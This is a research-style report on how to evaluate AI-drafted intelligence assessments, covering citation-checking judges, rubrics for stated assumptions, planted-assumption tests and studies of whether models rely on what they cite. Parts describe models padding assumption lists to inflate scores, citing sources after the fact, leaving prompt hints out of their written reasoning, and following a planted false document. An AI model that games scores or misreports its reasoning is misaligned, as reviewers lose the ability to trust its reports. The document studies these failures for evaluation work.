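Apart from the link tests, nearly all these results come from model judges. *DeepTRACE* reports a correlation of 0.62 between its judge's verdicts on support and human labels on 100 pairs, which it calls moderate agreement. The conference version says that it uses the judge's results descriptively and doesn't treat them as ground truth.

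People also disagree about whether a source supports a claim. When two annotators independently classified the same 50 sentences for Hirsch and colleagues, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.71. The judge's agreement with the final human labels was 0.62, only somewhat lower than the agreement between people on this task.

The eight judges that Leung and colleagues tested rejected between 18 and 47 percent of the sound citations. They caught nearly all the planted errors that reversed a source's meaning, but only about 86 percent of the subtlest ones, which included half-truths, understatements and claims credited to the wrong person or organisation. Misattribution matters most here, because the reader of a war report needs to know which ministry said what.

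These error rates can distort a score badly. If *s* is the true share of sound citations, *r* the share of sound ones that the judge rejects, and *a* the share of unsupported ones that it accepts, then:

reported support = *s* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*) × *a*

The measured share of supported citations depends on which model checks them. In the PwC test, GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47 percent of sound citations and accepted about 2 percent of unsupported ones, while GPT-5.4-mini rejected about 18 percent of sound citations and accepted about 14 percent of unsupported ones. At those rates, if 60 percent of a report's citations were sound, GPT-OSS-120B would accept 33 percent of all its citations and GPT-5.4-mini would accept 55 percent.

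The scores in *Cited but Not Verified* may therefore be too low, but only to a limited extent. Its judge accepted 77 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's citations, so even if all of that model's citations were sound, the judge wrongly rejected only 23 percent. The judge accepted 48 percent of GPT-5.4's citations. If it was equally strict with both models, at most 62 percent of GPT-5.4's citations were sound (0.48 ÷ 0.77), which leaves at least 38 percent unsound.

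A judge with known error rates is more useful for sorting citations than for giving a final score. Suppose GPT-5.4-mini checks 100 citations, of which 40 are unsupported. It would flag about 45, including about 34 of the unsupported ones. A person who reads the flagged citations would find most of the unsupported ones, but about 6 would remain among the 55 that the judge passed. The judge should also quote the passage behind each verdict. A program can then confirm that the passage is on the page, and the person can decide in a few seconds whether it supports the claim.

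### How many citations to check by hand

Official documents need these checks as much as chatbot answers do. In a report from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong. In South Africa's draft AI policy, at least six of 67 citations were fabricated. Analysts treat such documents as primary sources, so a model that copies a claim and its footnote from one can pass on the error.

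Reviewers often save time by checking a random sample of footnotes. In the ENISA report, 26 of the 492 footnotes have errors, so the chance that the first footnote drawn is sound is 466/492. If it is, the chance for the second is 465/491, and so on. Multiplying 30 such fractions gives about 0.19, which is the chance that a reviewer who checked 30 footnotes would miss all 26 errors.

| Citations checked at random | Chance of missing every error: ENISA | South African draft policy |
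|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 36% |
| 30 | 19% | 2% |
| 53 | 5% | Almost 0% |

If a sample of 30 citations from a long document contains no errors, that is good evidence that the document's error rate is below 10 percent, because at a rate of 10 percent or more, a sample that size would be free of errors at most about 4 percent of the time. It is weak evidence against an error rate of 5 percent, which is roughly what the ENISA report had. Even when checking a sample turns up an error, most of the other errors remain in the document.

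Sampling makes sense only for the fourth check. There is little reason to sample when checking whether sources exist, since looking up 67 titles takes a few hours at most and a program can test 492 links in minutes. People should draw the sample at random from the whole document instead of taking the first 30 citations, because a model may have drafted only some of the chapters, and the errors will then be concentrated there.

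### Which citations to check first

Checking a random sample of citations gives each one equal weight, but some errors do more damage than others. In the Chinese ship report, the decision to board depended on the identification of the cargo. A reviewer who confirmed only the ship's name, position and manifest could still have let the operation go ahead.

In the strait memo, the law matters most because it is the only evidence that clearly fits a closure better than an exercise. If the analyst learned that parliament had debated the law but never passed it, an exercise would become more plausible, and the analyst might have to drop the word "probably". The memo's conclusion would stay the same if Teland had bought 5 percent of Norland's exports instead of 6.

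The analyst should therefore read the whole law, in the original language if possible, and not just the sentence the model quoted. They should check whether it is in force, whether an earlier clause defines "foreign merchant ships" more narrowly, and whether the power to stop ships applies in the strait at all times or only in an emergency. It is also worth looking for a later amendment or court ruling, as the second agent in Singha Roy and colleagues' method looks for evidence against a conclusion. A model can help find these passages, but a person should read them.

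For a longer assessment, the work could go in this order:

1. Run a program over every citation to find dead links and documents that may not exist.
2. List the statements that the main judgments depend on, and have a person read the source of each one.
3. Let a model judge sort the remaining citations, and read those it flags.
4. Draw a random sample from the citations that the judge passed.

If the fourth step turns up a bad citation, the reviewer should find out what caused it before deciding what else to read. If the model dropped "the ministry says" from one claim, it probably dropped similar attributions elsewhere, and the reviewer will find them faster by searching the draft for every claim that came from a ministry than by checking a larger sample.

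## Scoring whether assumptions were marked

The strait memo could pass every citation check and still be wrong on 2 August because another country's warships had escorted Teland's freighters. The first draft did not mention escorts, and checking its six links would not have revealed the omission.

Omissions like this are harder to score than bad citations. A reviewer can check a cited statement against its page, but an unstated assumption has no page to check. No list of a memo's unstated assumptions is complete, since someone can always think of another. Experts also differ on which assumptions matter. A naval officer may worry most about fuel and crews, and an economist about how much lost trade Norland can withstand.

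### A rubric with four criteria

ODNI has a rating scale for grading analysis against Directive 203, but the document describing it did not appear to be public when van Gelder discussed its problems in *the odni rating scale issues abound* (2019). *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the scale has four levels for nearly every standard (poor, fair, good and excellent), with detailed conditions for each level. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) adapts the directive's nine standards to AI systems and scores them from 0 for poor to 3 for excellent. The rubric below uses the same four levels but covers only how a text handles its assumptions.

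| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions stated | None, or only as if they were facts | Some, but one that could overturn the judgment is missing | All that could overturn the judgment | The same, with a note on which ones anyone has checked |
| Effect on the conclusion | Not mentioned | The text says only that the judgment depends on them | The text says how the judgment would change if some of them failed | The text says this for each of them |
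| Facts free of hidden inference | A fact behind the main judgment goes beyond its source | Only minor facts do | No fact does, but some wording is loaded | Every fact is in plain words that its source bears out |
| Alternatives considered | None | Mentioned | Compared with the evidence | Compared, with a sign that would favour the alternative |

The third criterion applies only to sentences that cite a source, so that the writer doesn't lose points twice for an assumption written as a fact. "Norland's navy retaliated by moving six patrol ships", with a link to the satellite report, would score 0, because a satellite can't show that the move was retaliation.

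The first draft of the strait memo scores 0, 0, 3 and 1. It presents two assumptions as facts, omits the third and doesn't explain what depends on them. Its six sourced sentences are clean. It mentions that the ministry calls the deployment an exercise but doesn't evaluate that explanation.

The version with the 55 percent estimate scores 2, 2, 3 and 1. It states all three assumptions, but doesn't say whether anyone has looked for signs of an escort. It says what an escort would do to the estimate, but not what would happen if the leadership proved unwilling to lose the trade. It also still ignores the exercise, which two more sentences would fix:

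> An exercise would also explain the ships and the firing warning, but not the new law. If the ships leave Hald when the warning expires on 31 July, we will consider an exercise much more likely.

It's better to report the four scores separately than to add them up. The first draft would get 4 points out of 12 without marking any assumptions, and the later version's total of 8 would hide that it never considers the exercise.

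### Counting assumptions against a list

Reviewers who want a number for how many assumptions a model found need a list to compare with. Each reviewer should write one alone, before seeing the model's answer, and the group can then keep the assumptions on which they agree. Suppose the reviewers of the strait memo agree on three: the leadership accepts the lost trade, the navy can sustain patrols, and no outside navy will escort ships. A model asked for the memo's assumptions lists four:

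1. Norland's leadership accepts the lost trade.
2. Norland's navy can sustain patrols.
3. The navigation warning is genuine.
4. Teland's navy will not challenge the patrols.

The first two match the reviewers' list. The third is almost certainly true, and the fourth is pointless because Teland has no warships.

assumption recall = 2 matches ÷ 3 on the reviewers' list = 67%

assumption precision = 2 matches ÷ 4 on the model's list = 50%

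These scores depend heavily on the reviewers' list. If the model finds an important assumption that all the reviewers missed, it counts as an error and lowers the model's precision. Reviewers should therefore read the unmatched items before scoring, add any they now accept, and use the same final list for every model they compare.

A model can also raise its score by listing trivial assumptions. If it lists twenty, one will probably be some version of the missing escort. Its recall rises to 100 percent, but only three of the twenty are useful, so its precision falls to 15 percent. Anyone who ranks models by recall alone will still choose this model.

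Precision no longer protects against this if a model judge replaces the reviewers' list and checks only whether the memo takes each item for granted. The memo assumes the navigation warning is genuine, so three of the four items pass, or 75 percent. If the model being scored adds six more premises like this, such as that the customs data aren't forged and the strait stays deep enough for ships, nine of ten pass and the score rises to 90 percent, even though the escort is still missing.

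Weighting each assumption by its effect on the conclusion removes most of this reward. The weight could be how much the estimate would rise if the assumption were confirmed. In the earlier arithmetic, which started from 55 percent, that gives 15 points for the patrols, 9 for the lost trade and 4 for the escorts. The model found the first two, which account for 24 of the 28 points, so its weighted recall is 86 percent.

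This weight depends on how likely an assumption is to fail and how much damage its failure would do. Listing the premise that the navigation warning is genuine might add a tenth of a point, so a long list of such premises barely changes the score. To measure precision, reviewers can divide the number of items worth at least one point by the total number listed, which gives the model 2 out of 4 for its first list and 2 out of 10 for the padded one.

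An analyst who is too sure of an assumption will give it too little weight. The escort assumption gets only 4 points because the analyst was 90 percent sure that no escort would come. If the right figure is 60 percent, its weight is about 16 points, more than either of the others, and the model's weighted recall drops to about 50 percent. Somebody who didn't write the memo should therefore set the probabilities used to calculate the weights.

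Reviewers who distrust such numbers can grade omissions by severity instead. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for military planning, grades with yes-or-no criteria, each with a citation to American planning doctrine. It labels each criterion as extraction, synthesis or inference, and has a severity scale for critical omissions and for behaviour that is harmful under that doctrine. For the strait memo, an omission could count as critical if the assumption's failure would reverse the judgment. Omitting the escort assumption would then be critical, because the escort's arrival cuts the estimate to 20 percent. Reviewers could refuse to pass any memo with a critical omission.

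### How far raters agree

Marcoci and colleagues tested whether people can apply the Directive 203 standards consistently. Fifteen raters scored the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a slightly reworded version of ODNI's rating scale. The researchers left out the standard on changes from earlier judgments because there were no earlier reports. The raters trained for two hours, discussed sample reports until they agreed on how to interpret the criteria, and worked alone over four days.

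The researchers used the intraclass correlation to measure how closely raters agreed on the total scores. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high when raters' scores for the same report vary little compared with the variation between reports.

| Number of raters whose scores are averaged | Intraclass correlation | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good |
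| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

A single rater's score for a report is therefore unreliable, even if the rater has been trained. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters, though the reliability of three raters only just counts as good, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.80.

Removing the criterion on graphics and other visual information, which hardly applied to these problems, raised agreement among three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters. An organisation with a limited budget for reviewers might therefore improve agreement more by deleting a vague criterion than by hiring another person.

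One rater felt that the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the writer had done it badly. That is a serious weakness in a test of language models, because a model can add a "Key assumptions" heading to any report. Another rater pointed out that a report could state a probability without explaining it and still get "fair", but lose marks for explaining it wrongly. A rubric for assumptions should not penalise a flawed explanation more than a missing one, because a model that learns to omit its reasoning is worse than one that explains it imperfectly.

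The raters were humanities postgraduates with experience of marking essays, not intelligence officers. Marcoci and colleagues leave open whether senior assessors would agree more, since experience might help but real intelligence problems are harder to assess than self-contained exercises. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the raters were right. Averaging also hides disagreement: scores of 1, 2 and 3 have the same average as three scores of 2. For a single memo, the reasons behind the 1 and the 3 are more useful than the average.

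No later study seems to have measured how well raters agree when they apply Directive 203. Forum AI's experts agreed well when they sorted sources into types, but that is a much narrower task than judging whether a memo has explained its assumptions.

### What security analysts want from a report

More recent evidence comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. When software raises an alert, an analyst writes a report on whether it was an attack or something harmless, such as maintenance. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (January 2026), Okada, Oba and Yanai of Panasonic set out what makes such a report good and tested whether models could recognise those qualities.

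Researchers reviewed 13 public guidelines and interviewed 15 practitioners from eight organisations. Most of the organisations had no written criteria for judging reports, but their experienced staff had similar ones in mind. The researchers turned these into 11 criteria. One requires accurate, well-explained facts with explicit assumptions and constraints. Another requires links from evidence to conclusion clear enough for a third party to follow and verify. Practitioners complained that report writers often don't show how they ruled out other explanations, especially false alarms.

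The researchers then had models score 50 reports, 40 real and 10 generated by a model, against items from a checklist based on these criteria. They compared the scores with experienced practitioners' average ratings on a five-point scale. In the simple method, a model received the report and the checklist items. In the full method, called MESSALA, a second model first broke each item into specific things to look for in that report, and a third step combined the two assessments.

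| Model | Correlation with practitioners: simple | Full | Typical error in points: simple | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.65 | 0.66 | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.28 | 0.38 | 1.52 | 1.06 |

Okada and colleagues treat a correlation of about 0.6 as acceptable. For the two best models, the full method hardly changed the correlation but cut the typical error by almost a third, mainly because the simple method scored reports too generously. An organisation that only needs to rank drafts may not need the extra steps, but one that sets a pass mark probably does. These figures combine all the checklist items, so they don't show how well the models judged assumptions.

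A second experiment comes closer to that question. The researchers took good reports and damaged them in one of four ways. To obscure the reasoning, for example, they kept the conclusion but removed the assumptions, baselines and criteria behind it, along with words such as "because" and "therefore". They then checked whether the model's feedback identified the damage in each of 44 reports.

| Feedback on the damage | Simple method | Full method |
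|---|---|---|
| Clearly identified it | 16 | 29 |
| Partly identified it | 15 | 9 |
| Missed it | 13 | 6 |

Okada and colleagues report that the full method at least partly identified 86.4 percent of the defects and clearly identified 66 percent. It at least partly identified the problem in 10 of the 12 reports with obscured reasoning. Every report in the experiment was damaged, so these figures don't measure how often the method raises false alarms. One practitioner in a separate part of the study said the full method sometimes made too much of minor issues, which suggests that false alarms would be worth measuring.

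### The survey and CyberThreat-Eval

The wider research on AI and open sources contains little about assumptions. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, July 2026) reviewed 74 studies and distinguished drafting a report from producing verified intelligence. Verified intelligence must let readers trace every claim to a source, state calibrated confidence, and show where sources disagree, and an analyst must review it for errors and planted falsehoods. None of the 74 studies shows a system that fully meets this standard.

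A system that meets the full standard could still exist, because most of the studies didn't test for it. More than twenty studies named hallucination as a concern, for example, but only one measured its overall rate in an open-source intelligence system. The researchers selected the 74 studies partly by expert judgment, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set. Their standard also doesn't explicitly require a writer to mark assumptions. A writer could trace every fact and report a calibrated 55 percent without telling the reader that the estimate assumes no escort.

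Palmieri and colleagues base much of their view of report quality on one benchmark, *CyberThreat-Eval*. A team mostly from Microsoft (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) built it from the daily work of threat analysts at a large technology company. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two models fine-tuned on security data. Among other tasks, the models read 412 articles and wrote about the cause of each incident and the group behind it. A model judge scored the texts from 1 to 5 on relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, clarity, coherence and source attribution, but not on how they handled assumptions.

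| Model | Accuracy: cause | Accuracy: group responsible | Source attribution: cause | Source attribution: group responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that models are better at explaining how an attack worked than at identifying who was behind it, because identifying the attacker takes more inference. In the strait memo, saying what the ships are for likewise takes more inference than saying where they are.

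Palmieri and colleagues say the benchmark shows that no model produces acceptable reports on complex questions about who carried out an attack. Chen and colleagues are milder, calling the accounts of causes acceptable on all six scores but saying that even the better profiles of attackers need to be more comprehensive and better sourced. GPT-4o and o3-mini are also far behind today's leading models, so the benchmark can't show that all current models fall short.

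The benchmark's results may also contain an error. On the profiles of attackers, o3-mini and the fine-tuned GPT-4o differ by no more than 0.001 on any of the six scores. Two different models would hardly ever match so closely, so the figures for one of them may be a copying mistake.

The criteria from these security studies carry over to geopolitics better than the numbers do. A security analyst and the author of the strait memo both work from fragments, and both must consider harmless explanations such as maintenance or an exercise. But the security analyst can often ask the device's owner what happened or check the logs, while nobody outside Norland's government can look up what it intends. The real reports in the Panasonic study averaged only about 2,200 characters, and all of them concluded that the alert was harmless. A judge that handles those reports reasonably well may do much worse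 on a twenty-page assessment whose main assumption concerns a leader's tolerance for losses.

### Removing a fact on purpose

The problem of the missing list has a partial solution, which is to create an assumption whose absence is easy to detect. In a planted-assumption test, the tester removes a key fact from the sources and checks whether the model marks the gap or fills it. For the strait memo, it could work like this:

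1. Put together a pack of documents that includes a log showing that Norland's patrol ships stayed at sea for 70 days last summer.
2. Ask the model for an assessment ten times, each in a new conversation and with web search switched off.
3. Remove the log and every mention of it in the other documents, then ask ten more times.
4. Restore the log, remove a document that the conclusion doesn't need, such as a history of Hald's harbour, and ask another ten times.

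The answers from the third step should fall into a few recognisable types.

| What the model writes about the patrols | Result |
|---|---|
| "The navy can sustain patrols [satellite report]." | Fills the gap and adds a false citation |
| "The navy can sustain patrols." | Fills the gap without a citation |
| Nothing, with the same estimate as before | Hides the gap |
| "We assume that the navy can sustain patrols. No source found." | Marks the gap |
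| The same, with lower confidence in the estimate | Marks the gap and adjusts for it |

The other two sets of answers reveal whether a model calls everything an assumption. Suppose the model marks the patrols as an assumption in eight of ten answers without the log. If it still does so in seven of ten when the log is in the pack, the log has made little difference. A drop to one of ten would show that the model marks the patrols as an assumption because the evidence is missing.

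Invented countries suit this test better than real ones, because a model may remember a real fact from its training data and fill the gap correctly. The tester also has to search the remaining documents for traces of the fact. A press article that praises the navy's "long summer at sea" would give the model a reason to assume the patrols can last, and the test would then measure how well the model reads hints.

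The test's main limitation is that it covers only gaps the tester has thought of. A model could mark the missing patrol log every time and still never consider an escort. Removing a fact from a tidy pack may also leave a more obvious gap than real ones, so the results probably overstate how well the model marks assumptions. Reviewers therefore still need to write their own lists of assumptions for important assessments.

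The planted-assumption test removes evidence before a model writes, to test that model. The Panasonic experiment is similar, but it removed reasoning from finished reports to test a model that reviews them. Naboulsi's questions with no correct citation are also similar, but they test for invented sources. It isn't clear whether anyone has run the planted-assumption test on geopolitical material.

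The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* measures which foreign policy actions models recommend, rather than whether they mark their assumptions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, developed it with the company Scale AI. It has 400 multiple-choice scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and the researchers swapped different countries into them to produce 66,473 observations. In the two-choice escalation scenarios, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force about 17 percent of the time and a small Llama model about 45 percent.

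These figures show which actions the models prefer. CSIS designed the benchmark to compare recommendations, so it doesn't measure whether a model had evidence for its choice or would have told the reader what it was assuming. A preference could still affect an assessment, since a model that readily recommends force might also readily assume that Norland's leadership would use it.

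## Testing whether the model relied on what it cites

An analyst who already expects Norland to close the Osk Strait may put that expectation into the question: "Norland is about to close the strait. What is the legal basis?" The model follows the premise and writes that a closure is likely, then finds the law of 12 May in its search results and cites it. The law exists, the link works, and the text gives the navy the power the memo describes. But the conclusion came from the analyst's question, and the model would have written it without the law.

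Training data can have the same effect if it includes years of articles predicting that a real strait will close. In both cases every support check passes, but readers will be wrong about what the model based its conclusion on.

### An experiment with planted phrases

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for a citation to reflect reliance. The model must have retrieved the document, the document must support the claim, and it must have causally affected the claim. The paper uses the term "post-rationalization" for when a model answers from memory and then looks for a page that agrees.

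Nobody can directly observe whether a model used the pages it cites, so the researchers tested this indirectly. A model that cites pages because it used them shouldn't cite an unrelated page because of a few stray words. The researchers gave Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model, general-knowledge questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, added it to the end of another passage and asked again. For example, one question asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. After the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage too.

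| Passage that received the phrase | New answers that repeated the phrase | Of these, answers citing the altered passage for it |
|---|---|---|
| A random passage on another subject | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A relevant passage the model had not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The 57 percent is the share of planted passages of one kind that Command R+ cited. It doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are post-rationalized, though the abstract describes it as up to 57 percent of citations lacking faithfulness. Command R+ also cited about three of its five passages for each statement, so getting it to cite one more didn't take much. Cohere released the model in 2024, and today's leading models may behave differently.

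Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and required one citation per sentence, so a passage containing the planted phrase could gain a citation only by displacing another. When they planted the phrase in relevant but uncited passages, the citation switched to the planted passage for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9 percent on a set based on web pages. The one-citation rule may explain much of the drop from 57 percent, though the models also differ.

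As a control, they also counted how often the same passages were cited without the planted phrase. For the relevant uncited passages that number is zero, so the phrase caused every switch. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model did no better than the original. Their training rewarded correct answers but did not reward citing the right passage.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another explanation for all these results. Once the phrase is in the passage, a model that cites that passage may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They didn't check by hand how often this happened. At a minimum, the experiments show that matching words can change which passage a model cites.

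*How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) supports this with evidence from a model's internal workings. Van Dort and Heuss ran Llama-3.1-8B with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then swapped parts of its internal activity between the two runs to see which parts controlled the citation. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the name in the question also appeared in the document, and seemed partly separate from the process that produced the answer. If larger models work like this, they could cite a page that names Norland and the strait almost regardless of what it says about the law.

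### Removing the source or changing it

An analyst can test a particular citation by removing the source and asking the same question again. As in the planted-assumption test, the analyst uses a fixed set of documents, turns off web search and starts a new conversation for each run.

Suppose a model concludes that Norland will probably close the strait and cites only the text of the law. The analyst runs the original question ten times, then ten more times after each change. The table shows how many runs out of ten reached that conclusion for each of two models. The results are invented.

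| Documents and question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as before | 10 | 10 |
| Text of the law removed | 9 | 9 |
| Law and two news reports about it removed | 3 | 9 |
| Law and reports changed to say the navy may not stop foreign ships | 2 | 9 |
| Original documents, neutral question | 9 | 4 |

When the analyst removes the law, both models still reach the conclusion in nine of ten runs. This is evidence, but not proof, that neither relied on the cited text, and the second row alone can't distinguish the two models. Model A could get the same fact from the news reports, and it reaches the conclusion far less often when those are removed too. Model B reaches the conclusion whatever the law says, but much less often when the question doesn't assume a closure.

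Ten runs are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, since a result of nine in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56 percent to nearly 100 percent. The test can miss reliance when a conclusion has two sufficient grounds. If the ships at Hald were enough to produce the model's conclusion, removing the law would not change it, even if the model had used both.

Copies of a fact are common even within a single document. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. On one test set, about a fifth of the questions had an exact copy of a needed fact somewhere other than the location listed as correct. When models had answered such questions correctly, the researchers hid the listed location and asked again, then hid every copy they knew of.

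| Model | Still right with the listed location hidden | Still right with every known copy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% |

Each row covers only 25 to 32 answers, but the gaps are large. Hiding only one location would have wrongly suggested that many of these answers didn't depend on the document. GPT-6.1 Sol still got about half right with every known copy hidden, perhaps from memory, by guessing or from a copy the researchers missed. Yuan and colleagues note that even hiding every copy can't show which one the model read. This problem is worse in geopolitics because many outlets repeat the same announcement.

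Changing a fact is often more informative than removing it, because the documents then support a different answer. The analyst has to change every mention of the fact, or the documents will contain a contradiction. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, used this method with questions about scientific papers. Qwen3-4B, a small model, kept its old answer on 20.1 percent of the questions it had answered correctly before the paper was changed to support another answer.

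The researchers then trained the model further by having a larger model correct its attempts, a common method called distillation. Its accuracy on the original papers rose from 49.0 to 52.4 percent, but it now kept the old answer 35.8 percent of the time. That rate rose by about 5 points on the questions where the model had leaned least towards the original answer before reading the paper, and by about 20 points where it had leaned most. The riskiest subjects for an analyst are therefore probably those on which the model already has a settled view.

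Invented countries work best for this test too, because a model that keeps its old answer about a real strait may have correctly rejected the altered document as false.

### Scoring every passage at once

With forty passages in the prompt, testing each one by hand is slow, and the copies still get in the way. *ContextCite*, a method from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, removes many passages at once, at random:

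1. Split the documents into sentences or passages.
2. Remove a random selection of them and measure the probability that the model would still write the same statement.
3. Repeat this with different random selections, typically 32 or more times.
4. Find the set of scores, one for each passage, that best predicts those probabilities.

The prediction is a simple sum on the log-odds scale:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

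*p* is the probability of the statement, and each *v* is 1 if its passage is included and 0 if it is removed. Each *w* is that passage's score, and *b* is the formula's value when every passage is removed. The method also pushes small scores to zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few passages.

Suppose the strait documents include the law and one news report about it. The model's probability of predicting a closure is 90 percent with both, 88 percent with either one and 30 percent with neither. Removing only the law lowers the log-odds by about 0.2, so the law looks irrelevant. Averaged over all four combinations, the law and the report each score about 1.5. Without the report, the law would have scored about 2.8. Repeated removal detects both copies but divides the effect between them, so a very important fact can get a modest score.

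Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. It identified influential sentences better than the alternatives they tried, including one that used the model's attention. When they planted a hostile instruction in the text, the method ranked it as the most influential passage more than 95 percent of the time. That would help analysts whose models read web pages that anyone can edit. They could also judge a statement's accuracy better by checking it against only its most influential sentences than by checking it against the whole text.

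The method requires the probability that the model assigns to an exact piece of text, which many commercial chatbots don't provide. An analyst could estimate it by running the model repeatedly and counting its answers, but ten runs for each of 32 selections would take 320 runs for one conclusion.

### Pages the model read but did not credit

A model can also use a page without citing it. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the pages that search chatbots visited with those they cited, using about 14,000 conversation logs from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same question.

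| Model family | What the logs showed |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | No page fetched for 34% of answers; no clickable source in 92% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | No page fetched for 24% of answers; almost no uncredited pages |
| Perplexity's Sonar | About 10 relevant pages visited for each question, 3 or 4 cited |

A typical Gemini or Sonar answer left about three relevant pages uncredited. GPT-4o left almost none uncredited, probably because its logs seem to list few pages other than the ones it cites. Some of the pages it cited didn't appear in the logs.

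These figures count pages the model read but didn't cite. Some of those pages may have contributed nothing to the answer, so the number it relied on without citing could be lower. The omission still matters in an assessment of a war, because if a model takes a claim from TASS and cites only a newspaper that agrees, readers will judge the claim by the newspaper's reputation. Removal tests can catch this if the analyst also tests the uncited pages.

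The conversations date from March and April 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the count on 2026 systems.

### What the model's written reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some services show it to the user. A line in that reasoning such as "the new law makes a closure likely" doesn't prove that the model relied on the law.

A model's stated reasoning may not include everything it relied on. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models often used a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. "Norland is about to close the strait" is an example of such a hint in a geopolitical prompt.

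*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied a removal test to the reasoning itself, deleting one written step at a time to see whether the answer changed. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, deleting a step changed the answer less than 18 percent of the time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which had special training in reasoning, it did so 74 to 88 percent of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24 percent on medical questions. The tasks included judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, which a good model can do with hardly any written steps. A step that doesn't affect the answer may still be true, but it can't show what produced the answer.

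Models also differ in what their reasoning leaves out. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how models reasoned about sources whose message they opposed. In 65.1 percent of its traces, Claude argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's main failure was to discuss the document's structure and override its content without saying so. An analyst who asked for a faithful summary of a Russian ministry's statement could at least learn from reasoning like Claude's why a claim was missing.

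The research group METR took a more favourable view of chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, in a 2025 post, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. The two positions are compatible if analysts treat the reasoning as a lead. If the user's premise or an uncited page appears in the reasoning, that is a good reason to test it next. If only the law appears, the analyst still has to remove the law and see whether the answer changes.

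### Whether support is enough

Some would say this testing is unnecessary. A reader deciding whether to act on the strait memo needs to know whether the law lets the navy stop foreign ships, not how the model reached its conclusion. A sound argument remains sound even if someone found it by luck, and human analysts often start from hunches and look for evidence afterwards. Testing reliance also takes dozens of runs and control over the model's documents.

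This view also accepts citations that a system adds after drafting. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, but human raters in Saxena and colleagues' study scored them higher for support than citations written along with the text.

Reliance matters because it predicts whether the model will change its conclusion when the evidence changes. Suppose an organisation asks for a new strait assessment every week, and Norland's parliament repeals the law in July. A model that relied on the law will lower its estimate, but one that took its conclusion from the question will keep the estimate and cite something else. The new citation may well pass every check.

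*MedAgent-R1* (2026) compares two versions of a medical model that each answered about 75 percent of questions correctly but differed in how much they relied on the retrieved evidence. When the researchers replaced that evidence with irrelevant text, the version trained only on correct answers lost 5 points, and the version trained to use evidence lost 17.

Starting from the conclusion also makes support less informative. A model that searches until it finds agreement will usually succeed, because so many people have written about any important strait. Someone who thinks it is enough for the sources to support the claim can reply that the reader is missing the pages that disagree, and that knowing how the model reached its conclusion wouldn't supply them. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) strengthens this reply by describing how an early supporting document can lead a research agent to run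 similar searches, open more pages that agree and stop before it finds any that don't. Such an agent may rely on everything it cites and still produce a one-sided report.

More reliance on a cited source is not always better. Mistral may have relied completely on the Russian ministry when it reported the capture of Volnoye. *DRNOISE* (2026) planted a false document among the sources of a research agent running on GPT-5.4. By the benchmark's measure of deference, the agent followed the document 84.0 percent of the time when it looked like a trade publication's review and 54.3 percent when it looked like a cautious anonymous forum post.

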